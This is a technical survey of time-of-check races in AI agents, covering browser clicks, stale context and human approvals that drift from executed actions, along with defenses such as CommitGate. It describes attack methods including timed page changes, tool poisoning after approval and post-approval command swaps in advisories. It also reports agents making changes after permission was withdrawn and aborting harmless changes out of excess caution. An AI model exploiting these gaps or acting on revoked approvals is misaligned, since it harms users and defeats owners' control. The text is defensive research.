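An agent with exactly the right permission can still do the wrong thing if the page or file it read has changed by the time it acts. A browser agent captures a page, sends it to a model, waits for a decision and then clicks. It usually doesn't check the page again before clicking, so the click goes to whatever is there by then.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed the gap between looking and acting for a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that operated a desktop computer from screenshots. Over ten tasks, the gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Many web pages change in that time even without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the page. A person would see the ad appear and avoid it, but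 an agent that planned its click from the earlier view may click the ad instead.

### When the same action refers to something else

Plenty of changes make no difference to what the agent is about to do, so Jiang and colleagues define the flaw by what the action refers to. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it, and s_u the state when the action reaches it. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

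s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The second part is strictly enough, because an action can't refer to two different things in the same state. But detecting that a page has changed is easy for a program, and much easier than working out whether an action still means the same thing. The defenses below differ mainly in which of the two they test.

In one of the study's cases, a user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent reads a price of $500 and decides to click the purchase button. While the model is still working, the price on the page rises to $700. The button has not moved, so the click still lands on it, and the user pays $100 more than the limit. The page contains no injected instruction, so a filter for malicious text would find nothing, and the agent's reasoning was correct for the page it saw.

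Expiry fits the definition less well. If a one-time password expires after the agent reads it but before the agent enters it, the code and the input box stay the same. The only change is that the server no longer accepts the code. The definition covers this case only if a code's validity counts as part of its value.

### Ten browser agents

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on DYNWEB, a benchmark with nine pages they built and five real websites. They assumed an attacker who controls a website the agent visits, but not the agent, its model or the browser.

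| Kind of change | Built pages | Real sites | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Late pop-up, rotating advertisement, late-loading advertisement that displaces an item | Carousels on eBay and Amazon | 7 of 10 |
| Data | Ticket price, stock price, remaining stock, auction bid | Stock quote, Bitcoin price, shared spreadsheet | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | One-time password, CAPTCHA | None | 10 of 10 |

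Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five layout cases and failed the remaining nine.

These results show that the agents did not look again before acting, but they don't measure how often ordinary browsing goes wrong, because the built pages changed on a fixed schedule designed to expose the flaw. The failures also vary in seriousness. In two of the real-site cases, the agent only has to report a price that updates every few seconds, and an outdated figure counts as a failure. A person reading the price aloud might fail too. An expired password usually just makes the login fail, although an agent may keep retrying. Buying the $700 ticket is worse, because the user loses money.

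The three agents that passed the layout cases tell the browser to click a particular element, such as a button or link, identified by its place in the page's structure instead of by a point on the screen. If an advertisement pushes the button down, the click still lands on it, and if the button disappears, the action normally fails without clicking anything else. Midscene, another of the ten agents, can also read the page's structure, but it failed every layout case because it clicks by screen position.

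Acting on elements is a form of early binding and has the same limit as a Unix file descriptor, because a reference fixes which object is used but doesn't stop other things from changing. In the ticket case, even a perfect reference leads the agent to the right button with the wrong price beside it. With an expired password, the agent finds the right box, but the server rejects the code.

### Gaps between tool calls

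The browser race happens within a single step. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies races between steps, in which one tool call reads something and a later call relies on what was read. For example, an agent might read a calendar and then try to book a slot that somebody else has taken in the meantime.

Lilienthal and Hong's benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, uses the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. They examined the reference sequence of calls for each task and labeled the task vulnerable if a later call depended on something an earlier call had read staying the same. They found 56 such tasks. They then tested three defenses on an agent running GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

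Prompt rewriting has a model rephrase the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the effect was small because the requests were too explicit to leave much choice of tools.

The automated detector used GPT-4o to judge from the tools' descriptions which pairs of tools could create a race. A monitor then watched for those pairs and halted the agent before it completed a pair. This caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences but only 14% of those the agent planned itself. Unlike the human labelers, the monitor did not take the user's request into account.

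The third defense fuses two tools into one, so that ordinary code makes the second call immediately after the first. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model had spent most of that time reading the first result and deciding what to do next. Fusing therefore suits pairs of calls that need no judgment in between. An agent that has to read an invoice and decide whether to pay it still needs the model between calls. The fused tool also leaves a short interval in which another program could change something.

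With all three defenses in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. That seems to conflict with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the 66 tasks. The percentages measure different things:

| Result | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 56 of 66 | Tasks whose reference sequence people judged vulnerable |
| 55 to 53 of 66 | The agent's own plans that people judged vulnerable |
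| 25% and 14% | The part of those vulnerable sequences that the monitor caught |
| 12% to 8% | Executed runs that contained a vulnerability, across all 66 tasks |

The last row probably reflects what the monitor found rather than what people would have found. A monitor that catches 14% of 55 vulnerable plans flags about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, the combined defenses removed about three flagged runs, and most of the sequences that people considered vulnerable were never counted.

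Nobody changed a calendar or a file while the agent was working, so a label means only that a change at the wrong moment could have invalidated the agent's assumption. It does not show whether an outsider could make that change or whether the result would do any harm.

### Text that stays in the context

After an agent reads a file, the text stays in the model's context and can become outdated while the agent keeps working. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call an observation stale when it is still in the context but no longer matches what the agent would get by reading the source again. In their example, an agent maintaining an online shop reads that orders of $100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to $50, but when the agent is later asked whether a $60 order qualifies, it wrongly answers no.

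To measure this, Liu and colleagues gave agents 40 questions that required reading several documents. They altered a fact in the documents, then restored the original as soon as the agent had read the altered version. All three models answered every question correctly when nothing changed. When the fact changed, accuracy depended heavily on what help the agent received.

| Help given | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
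|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| A notice that a file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A required look at the exact change | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Automatic refresh of the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three are 2026 models, so recent progress has not removed the problem. The notice worked when it prompted the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file, but in only 6 of the 22 where it did not. Requiring the agent to look at the change worked better but used far more tokens.

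A system called Concord performs the automatic refresh. It records which file each passage in the context came from, and when the file changes, it either corrects the passage or removes it and makes the agent reread the file. The perfect scores cover only changes made through one editing tool that Concord monitored. Concord does not revise conclusions the agent has already drawn. If an agent had noted "within the limit, buy the ticket", changing $500 to $700 earlier in the context would leave that note in place.

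These tests measured wrong answers and involved no attacker. The same outdated text could lead to a wrong payment or deletion if the agent acted on it.

### Looking again just before the action

Jiang and colleagues' defense for browsers attaches two monitors to a page when the agent captures it. One records changes to the page's structure, text and important attributes, and the other records changes in the size of its elements. Both keep recording while the model plans. Immediately before the action, ordinary code checks the two records. If either contains a change, the system cancels the action and alerts the user. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

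They added validation to one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 DYNWEB cases ten times. A case counted as a failure if any run went wrong. Every case failed without validation, and adding an instruction to be careful about page updates made no difference. With validation, no case failed, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds a model typically needs to reason.

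An agent that never acted would also score zero. Jiang and colleagues report how many bad actions the validator prevented, but not how many tasks the agent completed. On a page with a stock quote that changes every few seconds, an agent that takes ten seconds to plan might never get to act. In the password case, canceling the action prevents a failed login but still leaves the user logged out.

A short window also remains, because the browser performs the final check and the click as separate operations. Jiang and colleagues measured it at about 0.13 seconds, roughly a seventy-seventh of a ten-second planning time. In a simplified model where planning time varies evenly between a and b seconds, the chance that one scheduled change falls into a remaining window of w seconds is at most

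w / (b − a).

With a five-second spread in planning times, the limit is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In a stress test that deliberately tried to hit the window, 2 or 3 of every 1,000 attempts succeeded. The risk is small for one purchase, but a website that many agents visit gets many attempts. The limit rises as planning times become more uniform, so the rate may not stay low for agents that are faster and more regular.

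How well a check prevents unsafe writes depends on when the change arrives. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a program that checks a database record and then writes to it in a separate operation. When they forced a change between the two operations, 45.5% of decisions led to an unsafe write, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with the check led to an unsafe write, compared with up to 66% without it. Checking again before acting therefore works well against accidental changes but gives no guarantee against someone who can time a change to fall between the check and the write. Removing that gap requires a service that checks and writes in one operation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could offer something similar by accepting a click together with a condition and carrying out the click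 only if the condition still holds.

### Newer agents on the desktop

Little of this work covers newer agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and placed only two, *Mind the Gap* and the DYNWEB study, in the category of time-of-check races. Xu's desktop experiments come closest to a later replication, but they use different tasks and a more powerful attacker, who can already run programs in the user's session. Such an attacker could do considerable damage without involving the agent.

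Xu tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus. When the attacker changed a web page's behavior without changing its appearance, 91% to 100% of runs produced the wrong result, depending on the model. The models could not detect the change because they acted on screenshots taken before it.

Xu's defense takes a new screenshot just before the click, compares it with the earlier one, and checks for suspicious new windows. With Claude Opus 4.6, it stopped all 180 attempts that changed what was on the screen, but only 1 of 45 that changed the page invisibly, and it stopped that one because of unrelated movement in the browser. Jiang and colleagues' monitors can detect changes inside a page that no screenshot would show, but not another program's window covering the browser, so an agent that works across a whole desktop needs both defenses.

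There were no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but with so few trials, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. At 10% per click, a 20-click task would have an 88% chance of at least one needless stop. The trials also took place on a quiet desktop. An ordinary notification changes part of the screen just as a malicious one does, so it would probably stop the agent too.

### Stopping only for changes that matter

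Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates will trigger their validator, but they do not measure how often. Zheng and colleagues measured the equivalent problem for 16 kinds of database operation. In one, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and is about to put it into use. An auditor's note and a failed validation would each give the snapshot a new version number, but only the failed validation would make it unsafe to use.

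Three kinds of check were compared. The first refuses the action if anything in the system has changed, the second if the record has a new version number, and the third only if the conditions for that action no longer hold.

| Check | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe writes under the listed conditions | Extra hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything changed | 100% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
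| New version number | 80% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| The action's own conditions | 0% | 0 | 5 of 5 |

The 80% does not predict the rate in a real system, because the test was designed so that four-fifths of the harmless changes altered the version number. The last column matters more. The extra hazards were ones that nobody had included in the conditions, such as a shared quota running out. Checking the conditions missed all five, while the cruder checks caught three, only because something had changed.

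*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) illustrates the same distinction with a refund of 80. If the refund limit changes to 90, the agent can continue, but if it changes to 50, the system must block the refund. The equivalent rule for the plane ticket is that it must cost at most $600 at the moment of purchase. An increase from $500 to $550 would trigger the page monitor but satisfy the rule, while an increase to $700 would trigger the monitor and break the rule. However, the rule would still be satisfied if the fare stayed the same and the departure moved to the following day. A system could use the page monitor to detect changes and the rule to decide routine cases, and ask the user about the rest.

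The information an agent receives after a refusal also affects whether it retries. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small open models, in cases where no retry was safe. When the models received only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried 48.2% of the time. The rate fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and its current value. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a similar approach for shared files, in which the system rejects a write based on an old version and returns the current text and the changes.

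The reliability of a version check also depends on whether the model or the runtime supplies the version number. When Zheng and colleagues let the model state which version it had read, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version. No decisions led to unsafe writes when the runtime recorded the number at the time of reading.

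## Approvals that do not match what is executed

The facts behind a person's approval can change after they give it, just as a page can change after a browser agent has read it. Approvals can also fail when nothing changes. Suppose a user agrees to let an agent run a script that tidies a folder. If the program runs the script in a different folder, the approval never covered that action. If the program uses the right folder but somebody has rewritten the script since the user approved it, the approval covered the action until the rewrite. Only the second case is a time-of-check flaw, and a developer who guards against it may still run scripts in the wrong folder.

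### Seventeen fixed flaws

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published examples from three products: the code editor Cursor, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on a group of machines called nodes.

Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories, which are vendors' public notices of flaws. An advisory, or its record in the public CVE catalog of vulnerabilities, had to name a version that fixed the flaw, an approval (or an allowlist entry or operator's policy), and a lasting effect outside the scope of that approval. The rules excluded command-parsing errors, forged approvals, approvals that a program gave itself, and actions that ran without approval. Santos-Grueiro also dropped four ambiguous advisories.

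In 12 of the 17 advisories, the approval never covered what ran, while in the other five it did until something changed. These numbers don't give a rate for agents in general, because 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw. Selecting the advisories also took some judgment. When a language model applied the same rules to all 21 candidates, its results matched 18 of the decisions.

| Product | What the user or operator approved | What ran | What the fix checks |
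|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A command, as displayed | A different program | The approval matches the exact command |
| OpenClaw | A command on one node | The command on another node | The approval names the node that runs it |
| Cursor | An entry for an MCP server | The entry's command after a later edit | The user has approved the edited entry |
| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | The script after somebody rewrote it | The file matches a snapshot from the time of approval |
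| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The action after the operator tightened the policy | The current policy still allows the action |

In the first two cases, what was executed could differ from what was approved even if nothing changed in between. According to GitHub's *system.run approval identity mismatch could execute a different binary than displayed* (2026), OpenClaw identified the approved command by a cleaned-up version of its text but executed the original, and the two could refer to different programs. GitHub's *Node exec approvals could be replayed across nodes* (2026) reports that approvals did not record which machine they were for.

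Claude Code had a related problem with trusted folders. *CVE-2026-40068*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how a malicious repository could pass itself off as a folder the user already trusted. Claude Code then skipped its confirmation dialog and ran commands from the repository's settings. Version 2.1.84 checks that the link between the two folders is genuine. As in the proxy attack, the system applied the user's real consent to somebody else's program.

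The Cursor flaw required a change after approval. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) describes a team that shares a code repository. Once one member had approved a harmless server entry, anyone who could edit the shared file could replace the entry's command, and Cursor would run the new command without warning. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reports that Cursor fixed this in version 1.3, released in late July 2025, by asking for approval whenever an entry changes.

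OpenClaw's developers needed two attempts to stop scripts from being rewritten after approval. GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026) dates the initial fix, which took snapshots of shell scripts and a few other kinds, to March 7, 2026. A snapshot check protects only the kinds of file its developers include, and a review the next day found that this one omitted scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. The developers finished the fix on March 9.

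Another OpenClaw flaw repeated the one that Bishop and Dilger studied on Unix. GitHub's *OpenClaw's system.run approval TOCTOU via mutable symlink cwd target on node host* (2026) explains that the approval recorded a working directory by name, and the machine resolved the name only when it ran the command. If the name belonged to a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another path, the link's target could change between approval and execution. OpenClaw now refuses such links for approved commands. This is less precise than holding a stable reference to the directory, but it is easy to check.

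OpenClaw now rechecks the policy when it delivers a queued action to a node, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026). As Santos-Grueiro points out, the lasting effect comes later, when the node executes the action. The fix therefore shortens the time between the check and execution but does not eliminate it.

Vendors put four of the five change-related flaws, and none of the other 12, in the standard category for time-of-check problems. MITRE's record lists the fifth, Cursor's, as command injection. Searching vulnerability databases by the time-of-check category will therefore miss one of the clearest examples.

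*When Consent Outlives Context* offers a way to find out what a product's approvals really cover. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) represents the stored approvals as G and the product's decision on an action *a* as

M(G, a),

which determines whether the action may run without another prompt. A tester first traces through the code which parts of the user's decision the product stores and which parts it compares later. The tester then keeps G fixed and changes one attribute of the action at a time. If switching to another node never changes the decision, the approval does not depend on the node. The rewritten script is harder to find this way, because the command looks the same before and after. A tester would have to think of the file's contents as one of the attributes.

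### Tools that change after approval

Cursor's fix covers edits to the configuration file, but an entry in that file may contain little more than the address of a remote server. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) warns that whoever runs the server can change what it returns without changing the user's repository. Such a change triggers no code review or automated tests.

A server supplies the descriptions of its tools, so tool poisoning can begin after approval. The server can provide a harmless description until the user approves the tool, then add hidden instructions. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in 2025 with an agent connected to WhatsApp. The tool's name and address can stay the same, so an approval that records only those will still match.

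The agent's application could adapt the idea of OpenClaw's snapshots by keeping a copy of each description the user approves and asking for approval again if the text changes. That would catch hidden instructions added later, but not changes to the tool's code that leave the description the same, because the code runs on somebody else's machine.

Downloaded code is easier to pin to a specific revision. Claude Code lets a user approve a plug-in at an exact revision, but a flaw once allowed the latest code from a branch with the same name as the revision to replace it. Since version 2.1.179, Claude Code has compared the revision it fetched with the approved one.

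### How frameworks tie an approval to a call

Agents built on a framework inherit its way of recording approvals. LangChain can pause an agent before a tool call, save its state and wait for a person to approve, edit or reject the call. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation, when several calls are waiting, LangChain by default takes one decision per call, in the order the calls appear, and it also offers a per-call mode. Santos-Grueiro found that version 1.4.4 matches approvals to calls by their position in the list.

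As of version 1.47.0, the OpenHands SDK, a toolkit for software-development agents, runs every pending action once the user confirms. Neither LangChain nor OpenHands rechecks the approval policy, or any outside fact the approval depended on, when the tool runs.

The OpenAI Agents SDK ties the approval more closely to the call that runs. In version 0.23.1, it looks up the decision when it executes the call, using the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, a short value that changes if the arguments do. A payment approved for one amount therefore could not run with another. But if the supplier canceled the invoice after the approval, the identifier and arguments would still match, and the payment would go ahead.

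Coding agents vary too. According to Claude Code's documentation, when the program opens a file, it checks a second time where the path leads. Codex's documentation does not state what a one-time approval covers.

Santos-Grueiro tested how much LangChain's approach matters, using support tickets and scripted approvers. After a model requested a change to a ticket, a script altered something that the approval depended on. LangChain then resumed and made the requested change, as it did for all 28 writes in the 23 runs that reached this point. The models could not have prevented this, because LangChain gave them no turn between the alteration and the write.

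In another test, the mismatch arose without outside interference. All five models requested two changes to a ticket in one message, and both approvals applied to version 7 of the ticket. The first change produced version 8, but LangChain still made the second. That second change was unauthorized under the study's rule. A real reviewer who had just approved both might well disagree, so some violations of a strict rule may be changes the reviewer wanted.

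### Authorization decay

The longer a system keeps an approval, the more likely the approval is to be out of date, even though the stored record looks the same. LangGraph 1.2.10, for instance, stores a completed approval with no expiry date and no way to withdraw it. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for the way an approval that was sound when a person gave it becomes less so as a task continues and circumstances change.

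An expiry date limits how long an outdated approval can be used, but it is based only on time. Somebody can rewrite a script seconds after the user approves it, while permission to read a staff handbook might remain appropriate for years. The problem is also older than language models. In 2024, a flaw let Jenkins, a program that automates software builds, rerun a script after an administrator had revoked its approval.

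The agent can also change after an approval is given. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) considers whether the approval should still count after someone replaces the model, or after the agent gains new memories or starts delegating to other agents. A user who let a cautious model delete files without asking has not necessarily agreed to let its successor do the same. The paper treats this as related to the time-of-check problem, except that the agent changes rather than the file. Good results from the agent's own sessions may be evidence of reliability, but the paper also calls for outside evidence, such as an independent audit, to support security claims.

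### Whether models notice a withdrawn permission

The model might recheck an approval even if the software doesn't. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a service. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval still held and the conditions under which the owner gave it were still met. Right after the agent finished its first preparation step or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions.

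Each model had 36 such runs in each of three arrangements. In the first, it received no signal; in the second, it received a factual notice with the result of the preparation step; and in the third, it could consult a status tool at any time. The table shows the number of runs in which a model completed the task with an unauthorized change. The last column shows the number of status-tool runs in which the model queried the tool after the owner's change.

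| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Queried after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface blocked many of the requests under its cybersecurity rules. The blocked requests were concentrated in certain tasks, so Fable's figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

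The results without a signal make the models look worse than they are, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no tool that could have revealed that the owner had withdrawn the approval or canceled the agent's line of work. Any agent that completed the task in those runs necessarily did so without permission. In the other 14, the agent could have detected the change by checking again, because a record had a new version, an earlier step was no longer complete, or a page element now referred to something else.

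Even in those 14 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 8 tasks with an unauthorized change, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable answered 11 of the runs and completed 6 with an unauthorized change. GPT-5.6 Sol had 25 unauthorized completions in total, and the other 17 followed changes it could not see.

The notice reduced unauthorized completions. Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs in which a model had behaved identically up to the owner's change, one without a signal and one with a notice. Sonnet's unauthorized completions fell from 29 to none in 34 pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 17 to none in 20. Qwen benefited less, mostly because it sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. This happened in 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions with a notice.

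A status tool helps only if the model calls it. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always called it after the change, whereas Sonnet did so in a third of its runs. The two models obeyed notices about equally well, so the gap between 2 and 22 probably comes from how often they checked, not how willing they were to stop. In a separate set of coding tasks, the release instructions named a command for checking the approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet had 12 runs in which the owner silently withdrew the approval, and the agent never used the command before first trying to publish.

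Fourteen of the 36 changes left an authorized way to finish, such as renewing an outdated fact, so stopping is not always the best response. After a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with authorization in 11 runs and Sonnet in 8.

Models may also stop out of general caution. In a simpler experiment, the system told each model whether a record was still valid, and the model had to commit the change or abort, with no chance to check further. Sonnet committed none of the 215 changes marked invalid, and GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4. But Sonnet also aborted 32 of the 54 harmless changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol aborted all of them, saying it wanted to check again. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 invalid changes and all the harmless ones. The commit option was called "safe_commit", which may have influenced some answers.

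### Full credit for an unauthorized change

A standard benchmark might not reveal any of this. τ-bench tests customer-service agents on tasks with a simulated customer. Santos-Grueiro took three of its retail tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a permission that the account's owner could withdraw.

When the withdrawal came immediately before the agent's first change, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma made the change in all three of their runs, and Qwen did so in one. The official scorer gave all 13 runs full credit because it compares only the resulting database with the expected one. The changes are hardly the models' fault, since the withdrawal came after their last chance to check. In another version, the withdrawal came when the agent first checked the status, and the reply included a notice. The same four models then left the account alone in every run,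 while Qwen never checked the status.

The scorer works as designed, but a team choosing an agent by this score could not tell whether the agent respects or ignores a withdrawn permission.

### How often to ask again

Asking the user again just before every action would catch many outdated approvals, provided the user read the prompts. Surapani and colleagues weigh repeated approval against approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start accepting them automatically. The habit is easy to acquire when most prompts are harmless. If one in 200 concealed a harmful change, a user who accepted everything unread would be right 99.5% of the time.

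It is unclear how many of an agent's approval prompts a real person reads before they stop reading them. MiniScope's confirmation rates came from simulated users, and the approvers in Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests were scripts, so neither study can show this.

Standing approvals, such as "Always Allow" in Claude Desktop, are a common escape. Four of the 12 advisories in which nothing had changed involve them. GitHub's *OpenClaw's allow-always wrapper persistence could bypass future approvals and enable command execution* (2026) covers commands run inside a wrapper, a program that starts another program. A user who permanently approved one such command in effect approved the wrapper, which could then start something else. OpenClaw now records the inner program instead. Its fixes for the other three advisories tie standing approvals to the exact arguments, the working directory or the node.

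These fixes are right, but they add to prompt fatigue. A standing approval that covers only one set of arguments doesn't apply when the next command has different ones, so OpenClaw has to prompt the user again. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* mentions ConLeash, a system that aims to reduce both overly broad lasting permissions and prompt fatigue.

It seems better to ask the user again when something relevant has changed than to ask at fixed intervals. Cursor does this with its server entries, so users see no additional prompts while their configuration stays the same. OpenClaw's snapshot check doesn't need the user while the script is unmodified. Deciding which changes are relevant is difficult, as it is with Zheng and colleagues' database records. Some of the LangChain tests tied each approval to the version number of the whole ticket. A change to a field the agent had never read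 then invalidated the approval, so Qwen lost four writes and each of the other models lost three.

The agent can also take on some of the user's burden. Notifying the agent that permission has been withdrawn requires no attention from the user, and the three strongest models almost always obeyed such notices. But the owner can withdraw permission after the agent has read its last message, so the service that makes the change still has to check permission itself.

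## Checking permission at the moment the action takes effect

Suppose an agent has prepared a software release, and the owner withdraws the only approval just before the agent publishes it. If the runtime checked the approval when it dispatched the call, the approval was valid then but has been withdrawn by the time the call reaches the service. Checking again later shortens this gap but doesn't close it. A version check by the service wouldn't catch the withdrawal either, because the files and their destination haven't changed.

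The service can close the gap by combining the check and the change into one atomic operation, meaning that nothing else can happen partway through it. This operation runs at the commit point, the last moment when a system can still stop a change from taking effect. The service locks its records, checks the permission, makes the change and releases the lock. If a withdrawal of permission arrives before the lock, the check fails. If it arrives while the service holds the lock, it has to wait until the change is complete.

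Santos-Grueiro compared the two approaches on three test services. When something the approval depended on changed just after a successful check, the services that only rechecked beforehand still made the unauthorized change, while those with an atomic check refused it.

### Five kinds of evidence

An atomic check also has to cover the right things. Santos-Grueiro's rule, commit-time authorization, requires up to five kinds of evidence for each effect. Every policy must require a grant and a binding, but it can omit any of the other three that don't apply.

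| Evidence | What the service checks | Example for a support ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The permission is still in force and covers this exact effect | An approval to change the status of ticket 42 |
| Premise | The facts behind the permission are still true | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependency | Any steps that had to come first are complete | The approval process has finished |
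| Binding | The request matches what the grant permits | The ticket, operation and content are the same |
| Eligibility | This line of work may still continue | Nobody has canceled the agent's part of the task |

Different services may hold these facts, and each fact can be correct while the combination is wrong. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a reviewer gives approval 3 when a ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and approval 4 covers the same change at that version. Somebody later revokes approval 4 but leaves approval 3 in force.

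| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | In force | Revoked |
| Premise | Version 7, out of date | Version 8, current |

A program that looks for a live grant and a current premise separately will find both, one in each column. But no approval in force covers the change at version 8. If J stands for a complete justification and s for a kind of evidence, the correct rule and the faulty one differ only in the order of two words of logic:

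correct: there is a J such that, for every s, J's evidence of kind s is valid

faulty: for every s, there is a J whose evidence of kind s is valid

A program can enforce the correct rule only if every signed piece of evidence identifies the justification it belongs to. The program can then compare the pieces and refuse to combine those that belong to different justifications. When Santos-Grueiro removed that comparison from a test system, the system accepted the combined approval. This flaw has so far appeared only in constructed tests, and none of the 17 published advisories involves it.

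If two managers have each approved the same change and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough, because the rule doesn't require every approval to remain valid.

### How CommitGate decides

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, sits between the agent and the service. It receives the exact effect the agent wants and a list of possible justifications. The agent can pass along the justifications' identifiers, but trusted code gets the evidence directly from whoever issued it.

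1. CommitGate takes the first justification and confirms that it contains each required kind of evidence exactly once. If anything is missing, CommitGate notes this and moves to the next one.
2. It looks up the current state, such as whether the grant is still in force and which version the ticket is at.
3. It checks the signatures, confirms that all the evidence names the same justification, and compares the evidence with the current state and the requested effect. If any check fails, it moves to the next justification.
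4. When a justification passes, CommitGate sends the request to the service. The service repeats the selection under its own lock and makes the change in the same step.
5. If none passes, CommitGate refuses and reports whether evidence was missing or merely invalid.

In the ticket example, approval 3 fails because its premise is out of date and approval 4 fails because its grant no longer exists, so CommitGate refuses the action.

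The safety comes from the service's check in step 4, and services that performed all the checks themselves were just as safe in the tests. CommitGate adds early refusals, clearer error reports and shared code. The 227-line module that evaluates justifications stayed the same across several services. It is small enough to meet one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, but the services and the code that gathers evidence must also be trustworthy.

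### When another service keeps the approvals

A ticket service can't lock the records of an approval service run by somebody else. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use permission that the approval service issues for one exact effect on one version of the ticket. The ticket service confirms that the reservation hasn't expired, uses it up and changes the ticket, all in one operation.

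The drawback is that a reservation can outlive the approval behind it. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock may be wrong by up to ε seconds, the ticket service might accept it as late as

τ + 2ε

seconds after issue. One ε covers an approval service whose clock is fast and so sets the expiry too late, and the other covers a ticket service whose clock is slow. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a change could follow a revocation by up to 10.002 seconds. Unlike an ordinary access token, though, a reservation permits only one change in that time.

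A shorter reservation reduces this risk but may expire before anyone uses it. In one test, 16 workers shared a client program that took a median of 342 milliseconds between receiving a reservation and using it. Almost none could use a 100-millisecond reservation. When each worker had its own process, more than 95% succeeded. Longer reservations didn't help when all 16 tried to change the same ticket, because the first change produced a new version and invalidated the other 15 reservations.

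The system in *CONTINUITY* (2026) checks whether the original approval has been revoked, even if the permit is still valid. But when Santos-Grueiro ran the published code, a permit issued for version 7 of a ticket also worked on version 8.

### Results with coding and ticket agents

Santos-Grueiro tested the check with coding agents built on OpenHands. The agents fixed old bugs in a Python library, ran the tests and published the result. In 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to production. The publishing service in these runs checked only that the code and its target were the expected versions. It published all 12 unauthorized releases, and the code passed its tests every time.

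With the permission check added, none of the 12 corresponding releases reached production, while all 12 authorized releases did. A service that checks permission is bound to do better here than one that doesn't, so the agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. Their instructions named a fallback, a staging server with its own approval. The agents published there in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. Two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, rarely reached the publishing step.

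The check also worked with LangChain. On its own, LangChain made all 28 writes after the facts behind their approvals had changed. A 187-line adapter refused all 28. After these refusals, the four larger models reread the ticket in all 20 of their runs, then made 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones. In a wider set of tasks, the adapter and the ticket service allowed all 62 writes that had a current approval and refused the other 69.

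CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds, compared with simpler code that made the same checks. Putting the approval and resource services on separate machines added another 2.4 to 3.0 milliseconds. These delays would hardly slow an agent that spends several seconds on each step.

### What the proofs assume

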